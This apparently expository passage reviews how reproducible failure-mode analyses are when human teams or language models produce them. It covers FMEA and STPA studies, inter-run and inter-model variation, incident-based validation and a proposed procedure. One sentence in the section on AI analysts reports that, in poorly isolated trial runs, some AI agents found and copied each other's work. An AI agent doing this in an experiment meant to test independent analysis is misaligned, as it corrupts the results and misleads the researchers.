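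The team included three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the system. Each member worked separately with one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B or OpenAI's oss-120B. One member gave the model the user manual and workflow guides, while others focused their prompts on particular risks, such as data-handling errors. The team did not standardise the prompts or the sampling settings, because it aimed to find as many failure modes as possible, not to test reproducibility.

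Together they generated 190 candidates. The team excluded 44 (23%) as too vague, implausible or outside the workflow, removed 67 (35%) as duplicates, and accepted the remaining 79 (42%) as new. These were valid only in the sense that the experts agreed they were relevant and made sense; nobody compared them with incident reports.

Whether a failure mode counted as new depended on how the team matched it with earlier ones. The experts gave the highest RPN to "QA step bypassed", in which a user skips the manual checks because they assume the system or a colleague has already done them. An earlier FMEA had listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues counted the two separately because they attributed the new entry to unclear responsibilities and the earlier one to excessive trust in automation. If the team had matched entries that described the same departure from the same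 function, whatever the cause, the models' highest-rated failure mode would probably have counted as a duplicate.

The study can't show how well the models reproduced the experts' lists, because the team did not report how many failure modes it removed for already being in the earlier FMEAs. It also did not report how many failure modes each model or user contributed. Even those counts would not have separated the model's effect from the person's, because each person chose both the model and the prompts. There were only 67 duplicates, so at least 12 of the 79 accepted failure modes must have appeared only once among the 190 candidates. The true number is probably higher, because some failure modes likely appeared three or more times.

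The models also scored the failures. The experts then agreed on their own scores without looking at the models' scores.

| Average for the 79 new failure modes | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' higher scores matter more because the models did not rank the failures in roughly the same order as the experts. The concordance index, which measures how often two sets of scores rank a pair of items the same way, was 0.53. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, but chance would give about 0.5. The design may have made the models look worse than they were. The scores came from several models with different prompts, so a score of 110 may have meant different things from different models. In addition, when two overlapping entries had different RPNs, the team kept the higher one, which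 raised the models' average.

Only three of the 79 had an expert RPN above 125, and all three concerned unclear responsibility for checking the system's work. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that such gaps were possible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

### Four comparisons

Nair and colleagues' participants varied the model, the wording, the documents and the user all at once. To learn why two lists differ, researchers have to make narrower comparisons:

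- the same model run twice with the same prompt, which measures repeatability;
- the same model with a reworded prompt, which shows how much the list depends on the wording;
- different models with the same prompt, which is the closest equivalent to a comparison of separate analysts;
- models against human experts, which is evidence of validity only as far as the experts are right.

For FMEA, there seem to be no published figures for the first three comparisons. Researchers have sometimes assumed that the first did not need measuring. For example, *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), which examines systems engineering documents written by models, treated the models as fairly deterministic and did not test how much their answers varied. For STPA and automotive hazard analysis, there is at least partial evidence on all four.

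### Stability between runs and between models

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The model proposes losses, hazards and a diagram of what controls what. For every control action in that diagram, ordinary software creates four slots: the action is missing, is unsafe, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

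The researchers ran five models on three systems: a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. With the same settings, the models identified an average of between 45 (GPT-4o) and 183 (Claude Sonnet 4) unsafe control actions per system. The researchers then reran four of the models with two other seeds. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of its average. The count therefore depended much more on the model than on the seed.

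Tetteh and colleagues also had four models analyse the tool itself. The counts of unsafe control actions seem to include the slots marked "not applicable". If so, dividing each count by four gives the number of control actions in that model's diagram.

| Model | Slots for unsafe control actions | Implied control actions | Safety constraints written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 25 |
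| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 241 |

If this reading is right, Claude Sonnet 4 divided the same system into about five times as many control actions as GPT-4o. In the hospital and STRIDE experiments, people drew similar diagrams of the system but disagreed about what could go wrong, whereas the models produced different diagrams to begin with. The slots ensure that a model covers every control action in its own diagram, but they can't make two diagrams alike. Newer models might differ less.

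Stable counts don't prove that the lists have the same content, since two runs could each produce 97 entries and share only a few. Tetteh and colleagues tested content indirectly, by searching each analysis for keywords related to 29 general principles, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. They ran a pair of weaker models three times under each of five sets of instructions. The fullest instructions gave the most stable counts, with a variation of 2.4%, compared with 18.2% with no instructions. But they also gave the lowest agreement between runs on which principles appeared, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 compared with 0.75, so Tetteh and colleagues' description of them as the most stable is true only of the counts.

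Agreement between models also depends heavily on the matching rule. The tool originally compared entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. It now counts shared words. A looser comparison, based on similarity of meaning, matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. The gap between strict and loose rules was far smaller for the hospital lists.

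Two of the tool's principles concern reproducibility, but they are instructions to the model, not findings. Under the first, the model should produce structurally equivalent analyses when someone rephrases a question. Under the second, it should state the seed and temperature, say when identical inputs may give different results, and recommend repeated runs or a comparison of several models. The closest test of the first principle used three descriptions of the same tool, with identical components but lengths of 66, 227 and 490 words. The resulting analyses contained 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions. The test used only one seed, so some of this difference could be chance, but the results give no sign that the instruction worked. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers have independently assessed the analyses, so it is unclear whether the longer lists were better.

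### Changes of wording and expert answers

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment to decide how strictly to develop each function of a vehicle. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers describe a hazardous event and rate its severity, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the others run from A to D.

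Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested how well nine models describe and rate hazards. They used 3,000 cases from industrial projects and reserved 1,000 of them for the test. All the cases concern a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Each case supplies the failure and the driving situation, so the benchmark does not measure whether models find the same hazards.

Each model received two kinds of prompt. One contained three worked examples, and the other added an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. The extra instruction cut GPT-5.5's share of correct safety levels from 41.5% to 21.4% but raised Qwen3.5-122B's from 23.7% to 53.3%. These shifts mean that GPT-5.5 changed its answer in at least 20% of the cases and Qwen3.5-122B in at least 29%. Across all nine models, the share of level A to C cases that they wrongly put in QM rose from 14.9%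 to 41.0%. A carmaker that relied on those answers would have dropped safety requirements because of a prompt change that many users would expect to help.

None of the models matched the experts well. The best score for safety levels was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them, but this is only partly convincing. The models were very good at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 on the chain of events leading to the hazard.

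Two safety engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90% of them, so disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain the models' low scores. However, the engineers were reviewing answers produced in earlier workshops, and they might have agreed less if each had started from scratch.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, product safety professionals assessed ChatGPT's work on six consumer products, including FMEA tables. Here too, ChatGPT was generally better at brainstorming tasks, such as suggesting failure modes, than at judgement, and some of its results contained errors and inconsistencies.

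Repeated runs with one prompt can hide this sensitivity to wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from experimental data, a task unrelated to FMEA. Each model selected similar sets of genes when given the same prompt repeatedly, but small changes in wording often changed the selection a lot.

### AI analysts with the same data

Studies of data analysis provide larger samples. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents separately test six hypotheses on the same stock market data. The agents reached different estimates largely because they made different but defensible choices, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares. Agents built on the same model tended to favour the same measures, and all 150 covered a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the spread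 of estimates. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, but mainly because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without proper isolation, some agents found and copied each other's work.

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), six AI analysts looked for choices that could overturn the findings of published cancer studies. Together they flagged 55 of 579 findings, 41 of which were flagged by only one analyst. Two of the analysts used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with different procedures. One flagged five findings and the other flagged 26. Based on the counts for each paper, they had at most two in common, a Jaccard index of no more than 7%. A medical expert examined ten flagged cases in depth and judged that nine did not establish an important change and that the tenth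 needed further review.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

Suppose the refund agent can fail in 100 ways. A language model has a 90% chance of listing each of 30 of them in any run but never lists the other 70, perhaps because its training data contain nothing similar. Two runs would each list about 27 failures and share about 24, a Jaccard index of roughly 80%. The capture-recapture formula would put the total at about 30, so the search would look almost finished even though 70 failures had not been found. More runs would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 30.

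Two separate human teams can also overlook the same failure, as the hospital groups did with omitted doses, but two runs of one model have much more in common because they share training data and usually the same prompt and documents. If the documents contain a mistake like the one at Palo Verde, where the software specification contradicted the original requirements, every run is likely to treat the specification as correct. Lowering the temperature makes the runs more alike but gives the model no new information.

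Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because it shows that a single run misses some failures the model can find. Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence than agreement between runs of one model, but many models are trained on overlapping text, so they probably miss some of the same failures. A stronger test would compare the model's list with failures it could not have read about, such as incidents that occurred after its training ended and do not appear in the supplied documents.

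## What the lists miss, and what combining several lists adds

Analysts can check a failure list against actual incidents, whether people or a language model wrote it. Shebl and colleagues did this for the two hospital groups, in what they describe as the first study of FMEA's validity in healthcare.

### What the hospital's incident reports showed

The groups' lists covered 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). They missed the seven omitted doses and two incidents in which someone had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. One extra row for omitted doses would have raised the coverage to 91%. A coverage figure like this depends mostly on whether analysts thought of the few most common failures, so a list can have high coverage and still lack many rare ones.

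The comparison was at best partly a test of prediction. The incident reports ran from January 2006 to January 2009, and Shebl and colleagues write that they recruited the groups in 2009, by which time nearly all the incidents would have happened. Even if the groups met in 2007, as the date on their slides suggests, some of the incidents came first. Participants may have known about them, which would make the absence of omitted doses from the lists more surprising.

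Incident reports are also a weak standard, because staff report few of the failures that occur. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems detected about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. In another study, spontaneous reports identified only 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, a failure that happens 50 times in three years has only about a 40% chance of producing even one report (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The 13 matching incidents could therefore confirm only a small part of the 83 failures on the combined list, and the lack of reports for the rest does not show that they don't happen. Staff may also be more likely to report failures that are easy to notice. An omitted dose can leave a blank on the drug chart, while a slightly wrong dose may not look like an error.

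The same weakness affects the check on scores. The groups gave most of the matching failures a severity between 5 and 7 and expected most of them at least once a month. The staff who reported the incidents rated the harm as minor or none and mostly expected a recurrence about once a year. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the groups may have assumed the worst effects. But a severity score covers what could happen, not just what happened to the one patient in a report. If staff report 1% of occurrences, they will file about one report every eight years for a failure that happens monthly. The rank correlation between the two sets of probability ratings was 0.77 but not statistically significant, probably because there were too few failures to compare.

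Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to the 56 invited staff who had not joined the groups. Only three replied, all consultants. One named important failures that neither group had listed, even though 14 colleagues had worked on the lists. These included not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's age and weight.

### Two methods at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. A matched group of five used SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. Both groups had the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks. The HFMEA session took six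 hours, including lunch, and the SWIFT session took two.

Two researchers independently compared the lists and at first agreed only moderately on which entries matched (kappa 0.48). They then added a category for partial matches and settled their differences by discussion.

| Match on the other list | SWIFT's 61 risks | HFMEA's 72 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 17 | 16 |
| Partial | 11 | 14 |
| None | 33 | 42 |

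The Jaccard index is about 21% if a partial match counts as half, almost the same as the 20% for the two FMEA groups at the hospital. It is 14% if only full matches count and 28% if partial matches count as full matches. Capture-recapture gave an estimated total of 190 risks, and the two groups together had found about 110 of them.

The groups missed each other's major entries as well as minor ones. None of HFMEA's 12 highest-rated risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven of them, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

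Both groups also missed hazards that the service already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly GPs, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group listed needle safety or the possibility of differences between the electronic record and the paper record that patients carry. Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the task diagram, which covered only work under the service's direct control. Sharing this boundary made the lists easier to compare but led both groups to miss the same hazards. Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

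Only one group used each method, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. Potts and colleagues also give no figure for how much both groups missed, because they compared the lists with the earlier investigations only in general terms.

### Tests on digital and AI systems

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) took two examples of digital control system failures from real events and applied six methods to each, including a functional FMEA, fault trees and STPA. EPRI researchers explained the work at a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

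One example was a steam turbine that drives an emergency cooling pump. When the water level in the reactor falls, a valve opens to admit steam, and a switch on that valve enables a digital controller, which adjusts a second valve. In the functional FMEA, analysts started from what the plant needed, such as water injected at high pressure, then asked what would happen if the system provided it only partly, intermittently, too strongly or not at all.

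No component failed in the real event, according to Thomas (2018) in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*. The trouble seems to have been the timing of the signals that started the turbine and enabled its controller. Thomas, an MIT researcher who worked on the project, reports that STPA identified the problem in a blind test, and *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* also calls the study blind. But the EPRI team told the committee that it had chosen examples from events it had already researched, so it is unclear how blind the study was. Perhaps only some of the analysts were unaware of what had happened.

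The STPA result that Thomas presents also lists 14 possible causes for a single unsafe command, from a badly adjusted switch to an unexpected type of fluid. Because a longer list is more likely to contain the real cause, a fair comparison of the six methods would need to report whether each method found the real cause, how many entries it produced, and how many of them were wrong.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes STPA seminars and workshops with 59 NRC staff. It reports that participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and that small teams with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results. The second finding would matter a great deal for reproducibility, but the investigation relied on group exercises and participants' feedback rather than a comparison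 of lists from separate teams. The staff wanted more experience with STPA to learn how much its results depend on the analysts' competence.

It is not clear that anyone has tested a published list of AI system failures against incidents that happened after its publication. Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA and Li and colleagues' taxonomy appeared only in September and October 2026, so there has been little time to test them. The closest evidence is that Li and colleagues found no counterpart in MAST, an older taxonomy, for most of their GitHub failures, though some of that gap may come from a difference in scope.

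A proper test would freeze a list, collect later incidents, and have someone who did not write the list match the incidents to its entries. It would also need a rule on how specific an entry has to be, because an entry like "The agent gives a wrong output" would cover most incidents without having warned anybody.

### How much each extra team adds

Since one list can miss so much, an obvious remedy is to make several. Suppose that every failure has the same chance p of appearing on any one team's list and that the teams work independently. Each team misses a given failure with probability 1 − p, so n teams all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Together they should find this share of all failures:

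1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The overlap between two lists gives an estimate of p, the probability that a group finds a given failure. At the hospital, each group found 34% of the failures on the other's list. With p = 0.34, two groups would find 56% of all failures, three would find 71% and five would find 87%. The gains shrink from 22 percentage points for the second group to six for the fifth.

This formula is too optimistic if some failures are harder to think of than others. Suppose that a team has a 58% chance of listing each failure in the obvious half and a 10% chance for each in the obscure half. An average team still finds 34% of the total. But 29 of every 34 failures on its list are obvious ones, which a second team is also likely to find. The expected overlap is therefore much higher than 34%:

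(0.58² + 0.10²) / (0.58 + 0.10) ≈ 0.51

Anyone who took 0.51 as the value of p would expect five teams to find 97% of the failures. They would really find 70%.

| Teams | Share predicted from the overlap | True share | Obvious failures found | Obscure failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 34% | 58% | 10% |
| 2 | 76% | 51% | 82% | 19% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 93% | 27% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 99% | 41% |
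| 10 | Over 99% | 83% | Over 99% | 65% |

These chances are invented, but when some failures are harder to find than others, independent teams' lists will always look more complete than they are. The milder mix, with chances of 40% and 10%, reproduces the hospital's own counts. With that mix, five groups would find 67% of the failures instead of 87%.

Failures that no team can think of limit the share of all failures that combined lists can find. If a fifth of the warfarin service's risks lay in its dealings with GPs, and the task diagram kept every group from considering them, the groups together could find at most 80% of the risks, however many groups took part.

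Analysts can get a rough warning that their combined list is incomplete by counting the failures that only one of them found. In Jacobsen and colleagues' usability experiment, the four evaluators each found an average of about 11 problems that the other three missed. A fourth evaluator therefore added, on average, about 11 problems to the 82 that the other three had found, and a fifth would probably have added several more.

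Extra teams help most when they tend to miss different failures. Suppose the failures obvious to one team are obscure to another, and vice versa, with the same 58% and 10% chances of finding them. Each team still finds 34%, but together they find 62% (1 − 0.42 × 0.90), compared with 51% for two teams with the same strengths. Their overlap drops to 17%, so this pair covers more failures despite agreeing less.

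This is a good reason in principle to combine methods as well as people. EPRI's researchers told the NRC committee that a reasonable effort with each of two methods might take less work than applying one method exhaustively. One of them guessed that starting from the important hazards might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages, but said he didn't know. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the committee, thought analysts could use an FMEA to show they had considered every item, and work down from hazards to make sure they considered every concern.

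The warfarin experiment gives this idea little support. Its two groups used different methods, and each found about a third of the risks the other found. The overlap was similar between the two hospital groups, which used the same method. Changing the people may therefore add as much as changing the method, although the shared diagram and facilitators could have hidden some of the benefit of using different methods. Combining methods is uncommon in radiation therapy. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

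### Keeping every entry or only the agreed ones

A team with several lists can keep every failure that anyone listed (the union of the lists) or only those that enough analysts listed. In the example with obvious and obscure failures, the union of five lists contains 70% of all failures. Keeping only the failures that appear on at least three of the five lists leaves 33%, slightly less than a single team finds alone. These include 65% of the obvious failures and 1% of the obscure ones.

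Requiring agreement can also remove serious risks. At the warfarin service, keeping only the risks on both lists would have dropped at least seven of HFMEA's 12 highest-rated risks, and all 12 if partial matches did not count. Discussion can have a similar effect, even without a vote. According to Potts and colleagues, the HFMEA group raised patients' understanding but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the process. The group's list includes only a narrower form of this concern, failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose.

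When lists are combined, somebody has to find the duplicates, and mistaken entries accumulate because separate teams are more likely to repeat each other's real findings than each other's mistakes. Suppose 147 failures exist, each team has a 34% chance of listing each one, and every team adds five mistaken entries that no other team makes. The second team contributes 33 new failures, the fifth about nine and the tenth about one, but each also adds five mistakes. In Nair and colleagues' radiotherapy study, the experts had to review 2.4 candidates from language models for each new failure mode they kept.

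Staff time is probably the largest expense. Each hospital group had seven members and met for six hours, so one list took 42 hours of staff time, and five would take 210. The SWIFT group needed ten hours of staff time, and the HFMEA group needed about 27, excluding the lunch break. The service could have run two SWIFT sessions with different people in less staff time than HFMEA took. But the HFMEA group also scored its risks and decided which needed further analysis, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

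It seems best to have analysts list failures separately, then use agreement among reviewers to check the entries. Reviewers would remove an entry only for a reason such as that it lies outside the boundary or cannot happen, not because only one analyst thought of it. The STRIDE experiment offers some support for this approach, because its student teams missed most of the applicable threats, while the two researchers who judged the reported threats seldom disagreed.

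### A procedure for a reproducible analysis

Three analysts could examine the refund agent in the following six steps. Experimental evidence supports some of the steps, but the sequence as a whole is an untested proposal.

1. Fix the boundary. Before listing any failures, the analysts write down which version of the agent they are examining, which tools belong to it, which documents they will read and how finely they will divide it. They keep a separate page for concerns outside the boundary and return to it regularly, as Potts and colleagues recommend. The warfarin study is good evidence that the boundary shapes what analysts find. The hospital study shows that fixing the start and end of a process is not enough to make two lists agree.

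2. Draft separately. Each analyst completes a list before seeing anyone else's, and the output of a language model counts as a further list. This step has the strongest evidence, since the second list added many entries at both the hospital and the warfarin service. It is less clear whether three people working alone find more per hour than three people in a meeting.

3. Write the matching rule before anyone compares the lists. Two entries could match if they describe the same element and the same departure from its function, whatever the cause, with a separate category for partial matches. Both of Potts and colleagues' researchers found that they needed that category, which is some evidence for including it from the start. Whether a written rule improves agreement between matchers is untested in these FMEA experiments.

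4. Match blind. Someone removes the analysts' names and shuffles the entries, and two people who wrote none of them separately group those that describe the same failure. The initial kappa of 0.48 at the warfarin service is evidence for using two matchers. Hiding the names is a sensible precaution against favouring a colleague's wording, but neither hospital experiment tested it.

5. Merge the lists and publish the overlap. The analysts keep every entry that survives review. They report the length of each list, the full and partial matches, the number of failures that only one person found, and the entries they removed, with reasons. Readers can then calculate the overlap under a strict or a loose rule, as Potts and colleagues' counts allow them to do. There is no direct evidence that publishing these figures improves an analysis, but an auditor needs them to judge how much a further analyst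 might add.

6. Check the merged list against incidents. Shebl and colleagues suggest giving FMEA teams incident reports and audits as sources, but a report that analysts have already used cannot also test their list. They can use older reports as a source and hold back newer ones for the test. A new refund agent has no history, so the shop would start with incidents involving similar agents and then match its own complaints and wrong payments to the list after release. The omitted doses are direct evidence that this step can expose a gap that separate teams share. When an incident matches no row, the analysts add one and note whether the boundary, the drafts or the review had left it out, so that they know which step to change before the next analysis.
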